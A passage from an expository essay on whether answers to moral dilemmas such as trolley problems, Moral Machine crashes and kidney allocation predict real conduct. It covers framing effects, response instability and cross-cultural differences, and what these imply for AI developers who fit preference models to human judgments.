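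Plunkett and Greene also argued that researchers didn't design these dilemmas to predict what individuals will do. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Psychologists can learn something from this contrast about how nearly everyone thinks. In Plunkett and Greene's view, criticizing the dilemmas for failing to predict conduct is like criticizing a visual illusion for failing to measure eyesight. If they are right, a dilemma can be useful for studying the mind but a poor source of training data.

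Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended the dilemmas differently, arguing that few people will ever face such a choice but everyone judges those who do. This defense applies to a carmaker that wants to know how the public will judge its car after a crash.

### When the victims are people

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) answered the mouse study with an earlier experiment of their own. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal instead of five others. When the choice was real, 80 percent of the British participants and 49 percent of the Chinese participants clicked. Among people who only imagined the task, 91 percent of the British and 73 percent of the Chinese predicted that they would. Participants were therefore less willing to sacrifice one for five in reality, whereas the Belgian students in the mouse study had been more willing.

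Bostyn and Roets suggested several reasons. The researchers had donated the meals, so the children gained overall whatever participants did. The children also lived on another continent and would miss a meal weeks later, while the mice were in the room. Any of these could matter, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which did.

In a later experiment, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, told 794 participants that two people were about to get a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to a third person. All three worked with the researchers, but the shocks were real. Bostyn's article *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* describes participants walking up to the third person, looking them in the eyes and pressing a button on their shoulder. This time, participants' answers to imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier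 predicted what they did. The paper calls the link moderate, while Bostyn's article calls it "only very modest".

Each participant watched the shock and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. According to Bostyn, a participant's first decision did not help predict the second. This is compatible with two-thirds of people repeating their choice. If 77 percent shock the single person each time, and the first choice has no influence on the second, then 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35 percent, will switch. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), an early version of the paper, reports the same share for the 438 people in its first study.

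If a person's choice minutes ago doesn't predict her choice now, we shouldn't expect a questionnaire from two weeks ago to predict it well. But the choices weren't necessarily random. Someone consistently committed to fairness had a reason to switch, because the people who had just been shocked had a new claim to be spared. Participants also gave reasons that the standard dilemmas leave out. Some thought pain was easier to bear in company, and some didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim.

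Button presses alone don't show why participants chose as they did. Researchers usually label pressing the button "utilitarian" and refusing "deontological", meaning based on a rule against causing harm. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticizes this labeling because it assumes a disputed theory of how people make moral judgments. A participant who shocks the single person because that person was spared last time is labeled a utilitarian, even though she may not care about minimizing total pain.

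Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, compared answers with conduct over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered life-and-death trolley dilemmas online four or five years earlier. In the new version, the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses, and pulling a lever would divert it to a side track. Participants made 15 choices, with varying numbers of bonuses on each track. One randomly chosen scenario determined real bonuses, and the person whose decision counted kept their own bonus whatever they chose.

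After Dickinson adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics, people who had always minimized deaths in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to minimize lost bonuses every time. People who had at least once failed to pull the lever when it would have saved lives were 18 points more likely to do the same with bonuses. But those who had pulled the lever when it did no good were not significantly more likely to do so with bonuses.

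A link that lasts this long, and connects imaginary deaths to real dollars, suggests that answers to dilemmas reflect something lasting. But the link is only a modest basis for prediction. More than 80 percent of people minimized the loss in every scenario that put different numbers of bonuses on the two tracks, so there was little variation to predict. "Dark" personality traits such as psychopathy had predicted immoral answers to imaginary dilemmas, but they didn't predict immoral choices about real bonuses. In the mouse study, too, several traits correlated with the students' answers, but none predicted who pressed the button.

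### Harm in virtual reality

Researchers can simulate deaths in virtual reality that they could never stage in a lab. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers on such work and found that people in a simulation generally sacrifice one person to save several more often than people who read about the same dilemma. These are some of the experiments they reviewed:

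| Dilemma | Participants | Would sacrifice one, in text | Sacrificed one, in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing someone off a footbridge | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Pushing, repeated by the same team | 62 | 10% | 63% |
| Pushing, with a device that simulates the force | 40 | 41% | 54% |
| Pushing | 107 | 31% | 43% |
| Pushing | 82 | 18% | 53% |
| Diverting a trolley | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Diverting a trolley | 60 | 77% | 82% |

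The first experiment comes from *Virtual Morality* (2016). The 20 percent figure is the share of readers who thought pushing was morally acceptable. Only 10 percent said they would push, but 70 percent of people in the simulation did, so the gap between prediction and behavior was even larger, at 60 points. The gaps for diverting a trolley are smaller, partly because most people already approve of diverting it when they read about it.

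One proposed explanation is that people in a headset see what will happen to the five if they do nothing. A follow-up to the 82-person experiment tested this by making the harm from inaction more vivid, but participants' choices didn't shift significantly. People in virtual reality do seem to give different reasons than people who read the dilemma. In the 107-person experiment, they talked more about the people on the tracks, while readers talked more about the consequences for themselves.

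Traffic dilemmas gave a different result. In *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), participants chose which of two obstacles a car should hit. In the first study, with 85 people, the obstacles were animals and humans of different ages and sexes. Some participants wore headsets and had about four seconds per choice, while others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Each person saw some choices as realistic scenes and others as text. A second study, with 93 people, used only human obstacles and shortened some of the time limits to between one and two seconds.

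Across all these conditions, participants saved children about 90 percent of the time, women about 60 percent and elderly people about 10 percent. In the second study, participants valued elderly people more highly in realistic scenes than in text. But the differences between formats were small compared with the effect of age, and Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that the methods measure much the same thing.

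They had suggested beforehand why traffic dilemmas might be different. The footbridge dilemma is designed to make people choose between saving lives and obeying a rule against killing, and people who feel torn may be easily swayed by how the choice looks. In the traffic studies, participants mainly had to say whose life they would put first. A developer who wants that kind of ranking therefore has less reason to worry whether it came from a website or a simulator.

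Neither text scenarios nor virtual reality shows what people would do in a real crash, because the harm in both is hypothetical. Someone who steers a virtual car is still judging a hypothetical case, though under vivid conditions. Even if the two methods gave the same results, both could be wrong about real drivers. The problem is clearest in choices about self-sacrifice. In one driving simulation that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, 70 percent of participants were willing to sacrifice themselves to save five to seven pedestrians. In another, with 15 participants, nobody sacrificed themselves. None of these people risked anything, so it's hard to say which result is closer to what people would do in a real crash.

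Simulations also record people's mistakes. In another experiment in the review, drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When one lane held five pedestrians and the other was empty, more than a third failed to spare the pedestrians. Eye tracking showed the drivers rarely looked to the side.

### What changes the size of the gap

Self-interest can't fully explain the gap between people's moral answers and their conduct. It fits the English participants who kept their money, and people who approve of self-driving cars they wouldn't buy. But participants in the experiments with mice and orphanage meals had nothing of their own at stake, and their conduct still differed from what other people had said they themselves would do.

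Social desirability bias may also play a part. In a news release republished by Medical Xpress (2018), Bostyn suggested that people who only imagine a choice can pick the most socially acceptable option because they won't have to live with its consequences. If refusing to shock a mouse looks kinder, this would explain why more students refused when the choice was hypothetical. The same explanation fits the meals only if clicking the switch looked better than refusing. Someone who decides which option looks better after seeing the results can explain any gap this way. A fair test would first ask a separate group which option looks better, then check whether hypothetical answers favor that option.

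If so, anonymity should matter too, but in these experiments the real choices were hardly private. The experimenter stayed in the room with the mice, and FeldmanHall and colleagues' participants had met the person whose pain they could prevent. They kept most of the money anyway. How much they felt watched was not clearly related to how much they kept, but only 15 people answered that question, far too few to rule out an effect. In the human-shock experiment, standing close to the potential victims instead of choosing from a distance made no significant difference either. Having people make the same real choice once in public and once in private would be more informative.

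Emotion may change people's moral judgments as well as their conduct. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) asked people whether someone in a small game show should press a button in a trolley-like dilemma. When the show was staged, more people said a player should press it than said an audience member should. Among others who only read about the show, more said an audience member should. Gold and colleagues suggest that people in a calm, "cold" state misjudge how they will think and act in an emotional, "hot" one.

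This plausibly explains why imagination misleads people, but not in which direction. Pucci and Gagliardi describe two virtual trolley experiments that measured participants' physical arousal. More aroused participants were less likely to sacrifice one person for five in one experiment, with 293 people, but more likely to in the other, with 40. In a third experiment, some participants received alcohol, which changed how they responded to other people's facial expressions but had no significant effect on their answers or their virtual actions.

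### Right on average, wrong about individuals

A survey can predict how many people will do something without predicting which people. Suppose 70 of 100 people say they would press a button and 70 later press it, but their answers have nothing to do with their actions:

| | Presses | Doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Said she would | 49 | 21 |
| Said she wouldn't | 21 | 9 |

The survey gets the total exactly right but is wrong about 42 individuals. Someone who guessed that everybody would press would be wrong about only 30.

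If everyone kept exactly £11 more than they had said they would, a survey would badly underestimate the average amount kept but would rank people perfectly from most to least generous. A researcher who knew about the £11 difference could correct every answer.

FeldmanHall and colleagues compared different groups of people, so their main result shows that the averages differ, but not whether the people who gave the most generous answers would also have been the most generous in practice. The mouse study also tested whether each person's answers predicted what that person did. It found a clear difference between the averages, but critics disputed its evidence on individuals. Answers also had little room to improve predictions, because guessing that every student would press the real button was already right 84 percent of the time.

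A single act is also an unreliable measure of a person. The mouse study compared each student's ratings of 10 dilemmas with one press of a button, and that press might depend on how the student felt that morning. Dickinson recorded 15 choices per person, which may have helped him find a link between answers and conduct, though his experiment differed in many other ways.

A carmaker that programs one rule into every car mainly needs accurate information about the population. An AI agent that makes moral choices for a particular user needs accurate information about that user, and there is weaker evidence that answers to dilemmas can provide it. A developer who asked each user 10 trolley questions and adjusted the agent accordingly would be relying on a link between a person's answers and conduct that the mouse study couldn't establish and later experiments found to be modest.

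### Three readings of a gap

Suppose a woman says that she would give up the whole £20 to spare a stranger pain, and then keeps £12. There are at least three ways to read this:

| Reading | What happened | Better guide to her preference |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere answer | She never meant to give up the money | What she did |
| Weak will | She meant it, but gave in to temptation | What she said, or what she would say after reflection |
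| Incomplete question | The real situation had features that she cares about and the question left out | Her answer to a fuller question, or her view after experiencing the situation |

Further evidence can help show which reading is right, since the gap alone does not. If she was insincere, she should give a less generous answer when she is sure nobody will see it. If she was weak-willed, she might welcome a way to commit herself in advance, for instance by letting the researchers spend the £20 on her behalf before the shocks begin. If the question was incomplete, her answer should get closer to what she did as the description becomes fuller, and she should stand by her choice.

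FeldmanHall and colleagues' second study seems to support the explanation that the hypothetical question was incomplete. People with imaginary money had no real temptation, and they could have lied as easily as people who read the short description. They still kept about as much as people with real money. The reasons people gave for their choices in the human-shock experiment also suggest this, since an ordinary trolley dilemma includes no information about who has already suffered.

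Yet this evidence doesn't settle what the more detailed version measured. Participants had to imagine what they *would* do. A woman who pictured the scene more clearly may have realized that she would be tempted and predicted that she would fail to live up to her own standards. The more detailed version would then have forecast her behavior better without better describing what she thinks is right. Asking people what they approve of and asking what they would do can get quite different answers. In *Virtual Morality*, the share of readers who approved of pushing was twice the share who said they would push.

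Regret is also hard to interpret. Medical Xpress reports that students who had pressed the button in the mouse experiment often seemed apologetic afterward. Some may have thought they had done wrong, but a student who was sure she had chosen the lesser harm could still feel sorry for the mouse, and would press the button again.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking participants, after a real choice, what they think they should have done and what they would want someone else to do in their place. If the woman who kept £12 thinks she should have given it all up, training an AI agent on her conduct would teach it to repeat her lapse. If she thinks £8 was a fair amount to give, the developer should discard her original answer instead.

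## Whether answers survive a change of wording or a second asking

People often change their answers when a researcher rewords a question without changing the facts, which psychologists call a *framing effect*. They may also answer the same question differently a few days later, which is *response instability*. Both complicate comparisons between answers and conduct, which assume that each person has one answer. A developer who fits a preference model to such answers may capture the effects of wording and timing as much as the person's preferences.

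### Saving 200 or losing 400

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 Americans. One group chose between program A, which would save 200 people, and program B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between program C, under which 400 people would die, and program D, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. A and C are the same program, as are B and D. Yet 72 percent of the first group chose A, and only 22 percent of the second group chose C. A health agency would conclude that the public dislikes gambling with lives if it asked only the first question, and that the public prefers to gamble if it asked only the second.

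Later studies usually found smaller effects. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that showed each framing to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If people's leanings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size could move approval from about 40 percent to 60 percent. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the journals, and correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22, or roughly a move from 46 to 54 percent. The effect was about as large in scenarios where no lives were at stake.

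Answers to trolley problems also change with wording. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, described the same outcomes to some participants in terms of killing and to others in terms of saving, and the wording strongly influenced the answers. The order of the dilemmas had less effect. It changed the pattern of answers in a series made up of a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series.

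Even the choice of adjective affects people's answers. Participants in *Wording effects in moral judgments* were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning, so the participants weren't necessarily being inconsistent. But a company that asks raters to flag "inappropriate" replies will probably collect more objections than one that asks which replies it should forbid.

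### Philosophers do no better

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, even though moral philosophers spend years thinking about such cases. They then tried to remove the effect in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), for which they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

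Each participant rated an action in each of two versions of the trolley problem, both with a runaway boxcar. In one, the action was diverting the boxcar toward a single person. In the other, it was pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or, for some participants, dropping someone into its path through a trapdoor. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the boxcar scored 3.2 on average when people saw it first, but 4.2 when they saw it second. Of those who considered diverting first, 24 percent rated pushing and diverting as morally equal, compared with 45 percent of those who considered pushing first.

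Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the other participants, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they had held stable opinions about them beforehand, were no less affected.

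The philosophers also answered problems modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's. When the outcomes were worded as people dying, 79 percent chose the gamble, compared with 32 percent when they were worded as people being saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent.

One defense of these answers is that the two wordings mean different things. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the first program better than the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, since experts presumably know that the numbers are exact. If people did hear the numbers this way, the wording should also have had the same effect whether a problem came first or second. Instead, answers to the second problem moved toward the answers people typically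 gave under the opposite wording, as if people were trying to match their first answer.

These results cast doubt on the hope that reflection will produce better value targets. But the participants had fifteen seconds to think and heard no one else's arguments, so the results may not apply to a weekend of discussion. Some evidence also suggests that people's principles are more stable than their judgments about particular cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62 or 46 percent of philosophers accepted it, depending on the order in which they saw the cases. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a difference well within chance. But the particular cases that philosophers had seen still influenced their views on another principle, about whether it matters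 if one harms a person face to face.

### How many judgments framing changes

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argued that critics had overstated the importance of such findings. The critics had shown that framing changes some moral judgments but had not asked how many. In one experiment, a seller lies about a car's defects, and participants judge whether this is worse if the buyer is a friend than if the buyer is a stranger. The share who said it was worse to lie to a friend was 88 percent when the version with strangers came first and 66 percent when the version with friends came first. Using the 22-point difference as a simple estimate, she inferred that the order determined about 22 percent of the judgments and that 78 percent would have stayed the same.

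She did this for every suitable study she knew of. On average, 80 percent of judgments would have stayed the same, with a range from 60 to 96 percent. The average would have been higher if she had included cases where framing had no detectable effect. She also pointed out that researchers tend to study strange and difficult dilemmas. Framing has less effect on strongly held opinions, so people's everyday moral views may be steadier than these figures suggest.

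But subtracting one percentage from another gives only the smallest share of people who could have changed their minds. Suppose 60 percent of people approve of an act under one wording and 40 percent under another. If all the changes go in the same direction, 20 percent of people change. But everyone would change if the 60 percent who approve under the first wording all disapprove under the second and the other 40 percent do the reverse. In the car example, the true figure could be anywhere from 22 to 46 percent. McDonald and colleagues criticize the estimate on similar grounds. To find out how many people change, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing and concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgments had become stronger.

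An average of 80 percent could also mean that everyone is open to influence a fifth of the time, or it could mean that a fifth of people are open to influence all the time. Demaree-Cotton raises this problem herself and suspects the truth is somewhere in between. She also considers what happens when several frames act at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20 percent chance of changing a judgment, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, but nobody knew whether frames combine this way.

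Her average also leaves out Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's dilemmas, because they asked people what to do, not what was morally right. That makes sense because she wanted to find out whether moral beliefs are reliable enough to be justified. But developers often collect choices, and by her method, only half of the answers to the disease problem would have survived the change of wording.

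Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can make a judgment stronger or weaker without reversing it. That matters for AI because developers often train preference models on ratings as well as yes-or-no verdicts. A framing effect that changes a minority of judgments can still reverse the majority view. If 58 percent of people favor a rule and a new wording turns 20 percent of all respondents against it, support falls to 38 percent.

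### Adding an option or a time limit

People's answers depend on the options they are given as well as on the question. Bigman and Gray let people choose to treat everyone equally, and other studies let them choose "no preference". Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, offered the "no preference" option to 406 people who each saw eight pictures of a self-driving car about to hit pedestrians. Participants could have the car continue, have it swerve and endanger its passengers instead, or express no preference. About half had only 15 seconds to answer.

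Overall, 62.5 percent of answers were to swerve, 18.6 percent to continue and 18.9 percent to express no preference. Swerving would have won a forced choice even if everyone without a preference had chosen to continue. The result was closer when the car had a green light and carried more people than were on the road. In those cases, 46 percent of answers were to swerve, 34 percent to continue and 20 percent to express no preference, so people without a preference could have decided a forced choice. Without the third option, the survey would have recorded their answers as preferences, and nothing in the data used to fit a model would have distinguished them from convictions.

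The time limit mattered less. About 64 percent of answers were to swerve under time pressure and 61 percent without it, a barely significant difference. The researchers dropped the 90 answers that people did not give in time, which could account for some of that difference. Changing whether participants saw the crash as a passenger, a pedestrian or an onlooker had no significant effect.

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that such surveys are unsuitable for setting the behavior of self-driving cars, but their results are less damning than that. Participants still favored saving more people and sparing those who obeyed the traffic lights, as the Moral Machine's visitors had. The new option mainly changed how strong these preferences appeared.

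The survey also asked people how likely they would be to use a self-driving car after each of six descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.56 after neutral descriptions, 0.43 after those that mentioned crashes, and 0.69 after those that described benefits and compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers. The researchers call this framing, but the descriptions also gave different facts. Someone who becomes keener on self-driving cars after learning how often humans crash may simply be better informed.

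Surveys of American opinion on AI in general show that wording can change the size of a result without changing its direction. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, collected five surveys that drew their respondents at random. Pew asked people whether they felt more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent felt both equally. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's, but they led in all five.

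The direction probably held because opinion was so lopsided. A change in wording that moves 10 percent of people doesn't matter much when one side leads by 20 points or more, but it can reverse the result when the public is evenly divided, as it often is on hard moral questions. A developer also can't work out from people's general concern about AI what a chatbot should do in a particular case.

### Asking the same person again

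Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, kept the wording fixed and repeated the question. They asked people to choose between two imaginary kidney patients at a time, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize. They analyzed answers from the 19 people in their first study and the 52 in their second who had answered at least half the questions.

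When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, people gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. In controversial cases, they departed from it about 10 to 18 percent of the time on average. In one of these cases, participants chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, and a patient who would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They chose the first patient 53 percent of the time, and the average participant departed from their usual choice about 14 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six repeated pairs.

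Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the second study, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair above, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. People were least consistent when the weights estimated from their choices gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests they found these decisions close.

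Some respondents may have been indifferent and picked either patient. Their preferences would then be stable even though their answers changed. But as Boerstler and colleagues note, the patients wouldn't be indifferent. Unstable answers are also a practical problem for anyone fitting a preference model, because answers are least dependable in close cases, which contain the most information about how someone trades one consideration against another.

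*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the experiment with more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and some completed five. In each session, participants saw six repeated pairs twice each. In the easiest pairs, seven of the eight characteristics favored one patient, while in the hardest, four favored each patient. People departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often in the harder cases.

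Both studies probably understate how unstable some people's answers are, because the researchers defined a person's usual answer as whichever one she gave more often. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would depart from her usual answer half the time in the long run. But if she answered only six times, she would often give the same answer four or five times by luck, and on average she would seem to depart from her usual answer only 34 percent of the time.

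### A changed answer or a changed rule

A person can change her answer without changing how she decides. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, a score difference of 0.2 gave patient A a 55 percent chance of being chosen, so someone with those weights would choose patient B 45 percent of the time even if her weights never changed. Conversely, someone might care most about waiting time one week and about dependents the next, yet give the same answer about a pair of patients because both considerations favor the same one.

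*Moral Change or Noise?* therefore measures two kinds of stability. *Response stability* is how often a person gives her usual answer to a repeated pair. *Model stability* is how well the decision rules estimated from her different sessions agree. To calculate it, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session's 60 answers, had the models choose between 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

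model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models from two sessions agreed on 85 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, the agreement corrected for chance would be (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

The researchers split participants at the midpoint on each measure:

| | More stable rule | Less stable rule |
|---|---|---|
| More stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
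| Less stable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Participants were split at the midpoint, so about half would have counted as "less stable" however stable everyone was. The more informative result is that the two kinds of stability usually went together. The method may partly explain this, because random changes in someone's answers also alter the weights a model estimates from them, so their rule may appear to change when it hasn't.

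To judge the size of this problem, Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions from the same simulated participant still agreed on only about 89 percent of pairs, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a rule exactly. For real participants in the second study, the figure was about 80 percent, a substantial shortfall of nine points. Models of two different people agreed 73 percent of the time, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. This last comparison is a little unfair, because the models of different people used answers from all of each person's sessions and were therefore more precise.

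People whose answers were less stable were harder to predict. *Moral Change or Noise?* trained a neural network on each participant's answers, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were less stable on both measures than for those who were more stable on both. For the less stable group, predictions also tended to get worse as more questions passed since training, which was clear for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. If these people had been applying a fixed rule with random errors, the error rate should have been high from the start but should not have risen. How they decided probably changed, although they could also have become more careless.

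### The best that any model could do

Instability limits how accurate a preference model can be. Suppose a woman chooses patient A 85 percent of the time that she sees a certain pair, and departs from this at random the other 15 percent. Two of her answers agree if both are A or both are B:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

If someone has an 85 percent chance of answering A each time she is asked a question, regardless of her earlier answers, two of her answers will match only 74.5 percent of the time. A model predicting her next answer can do no better than to say A every time, which will be right 85 percent of the time.

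| Departs from usual answer | Agrees with herself on two askings | Best possible prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 88.7% | 94% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 15% | 74.5% | 85% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% |

A model that predicts 83 percent of this woman's answers is within 2 points of the best possible score, so more training or a larger model can't raise the score much. Asking her more than once before training would help, because a single answer matches her usual choice 85 percent of the time, while the majority of three answers matches it about 94 percent.

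The 85 percent limit applies only to cases where she wavers. She may be almost perfectly predictable in easy cases, so a model's overall accuracy depends on how many hard cases the test includes. The calculation also assumes that her departures from her usual answer are random. If she favored patient B whenever she was tired, a model given the time of day could do better than 85 percent. But it would be a worse guide to who should get the kidney, since she presumably doesn't think her tiredness should affect the decision.

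Pooling many people's answers reduces the effect of random changes in each person's answers. If 60 percent of a population usually chooses A and everyone departs from their usual answer 15 percent of the time, a survey will find about 57 percent for A (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15). Random changes make a majority look smaller without reversing it. Framing is a bigger problem because it tends to push many people in the same direction, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

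### Telling learning from noise

Some changes of answer are improvements. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about who should get a kidney, and 4 of them changed their opinions while explaining their reasoning. A developer who gave their earlier answers equal weight would be holding them to views they had given up. Six participants said they lacked confidence in some of their decisions, and some said they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients.

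Counting changed answers doesn't show whether someone has changed her mind or is wavering. Someone who answers A, A, A, B, B, B may have changed her mind once, for a reason, while someone who answers A, B, B, A, B, A is probably wavering, yet both score 50 percent on response stability. The order of the answers is therefore worth recording, because a change that comes from learning should last longer than one that comes from noise.

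But a lasting change may come from fatigue rather than learning. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the participants with the most stable answers relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a developer should give more weight to their later answers, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would make the earlier answers better. The researchers acknowledge that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and they call for data on people's reasons.

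Researchers could get such evidence in several ways. If a participant has come to care more about dependents, she should change her answers in other cases that involve dependents. If she was only tired, she should consider the characteristics she had been ignoring again after a rest. A researcher could also show her both of her answers, ask which one she stands by, and then ask again a week later. This would also work for people who were wavering, because they could say that they find the patients equally deserving.

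The same reasoning applies to order effects. Philosophers who considered pushing the hiker before diverting the boxcar were more likely to treat the two cases alike than those who saw them in the opposite order. The first group may have learned something by noticing a real similarity. But both groups had the same facts about both cases by the end, so learning can't explain the whole difference.

A developer's response should depend on why people's answers change. If people are learning, it makes sense to give more weight to their latest answers. If they are answering at random, it makes sense to average the answers. If they haven't formed a view, fitting a precise model to their answers would attribute to them a preference they don't have. A system could instead leave close cases to a person, or settle them by a rule people have agreed on for ties.

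### Framing in real choices

Learning from behavior doesn't avoid these problems. Automatic enrollment raised participation in company savings plans by about 50 percentage points. That is as large as the gap in the disease problem, and these workers were deciding about their own money. A default differs somewhat from a change of wording because opting out takes some effort. That effort makes the behavior harder to interpret, since a worker who stays in the plan may never have made a choice.

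Real moral choices may be no more stable than survey answers. In Bostyn and colleagues' experiment with electric shocks, about a third of participants switched when they faced the choice again minutes later. Someone who departs from her usual survey answer 15 percent of the time will give different answers on two askings about a quarter of the time. The comparison is rough because a real choice changes the situation in which a person makes the next one, while a researcher can show the same imaginary patients repeatedly. Some participants in the shock experiment, for example, switched to spread the pain.

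Researchers can measure the effect of a default the same way they measure the effect of wording, by randomly assigning people to different versions. A company that trains an AI system on behavior recorded in a single version of its product doesn't have that comparison, so it can't tell how much of the behavior came from users' preferences and how much from the design.

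## How answers and conduct differ between cultures

Even if each person always gave the same answer, people in different countries might still disagree, and AI companies sell the same systems in most countries. Sometimes two countries have opposite preferences, as when one would spare the young and the other the old. They can also share a preference, such as sparing the young, but differ in how strongly they hold it. A single rule can usually accommodate differences in strength more easily than opposite preferences.

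### Three groups of countries

The largest comparison comes from the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues calculated nine figures, one per factor, for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then used an algorithm to group countries with similar figures. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" cluster includes Latin America, France and some former French territories. The same clusters appeared among visitors who saw only the pictures and not the written descriptions, so translation probably doesn't explain them.

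The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, as was the preference for sparing high-status people. Southern countries also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters had about the same preference for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally.

These differences are mostly in strength, which is easy to miss because the researchers compared the countries on a standardized scale. For each factor, they subtracted the average across countries from each country's value and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the average for age is 0.49 and the standard deviation is 0.06 (an invented figure). A country at 0.40 then scores (0.40 − 0.49) / 0.06 = −1.5. Visitors from this country still spared the younger group 70 percent of the time, though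 the negative score looks like opposition to sparing the young.

Countries whose people answer the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, much as Americans do also tended to resemble the United States on the Moral Machine. Across 72 countries, the rank correlation between distance from the United States on the survey and distance on the Moral Machine was 0.49. Squaring the correlation gives 0.24, so distance on the survey accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the countries' Moral Machine ranks.

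### Who visited the website

People chose to visit the Moral Machine, which matters even more for comparing countries than for describing one. If visitors differed from their compatriots in the same way everywhere, the measured differences between countries would still be right. But suppose 80 percent of young graduates in each of two countries would spare a child, while among everyone else 75 percent would in one country and 45 percent in the other. A website that attracted only young graduates would find no difference between the countries. A website could also find a false difference between two countries where each group answers the same way, if it attracted graduates in one and a cross-section of the public in the other.

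Small samples make some countries' figures noisy. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. A session includes two crashes about age, so 101 people who each completed one session would judge about 202. If they spared the younger group 74.5 percent of the time, that share would have a standard error of √(0.745 × 0.255 / 202), or about 0.031. The country's figure for age is twice the share minus one, so its standard error would be about 0.061. If the true figure were 0.49, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.37 to 0.61.

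Awad and colleagues answer that their clusters resemble groupings other researchers had already found, and that the results correlate with economic statistics. Pure noise wouldn't produce either pattern, but self-selection could, because the people who find and use a viral English-language website, or even a translated one, may be a more privileged group in a poor country than in a rich one.

### The same order, different levels

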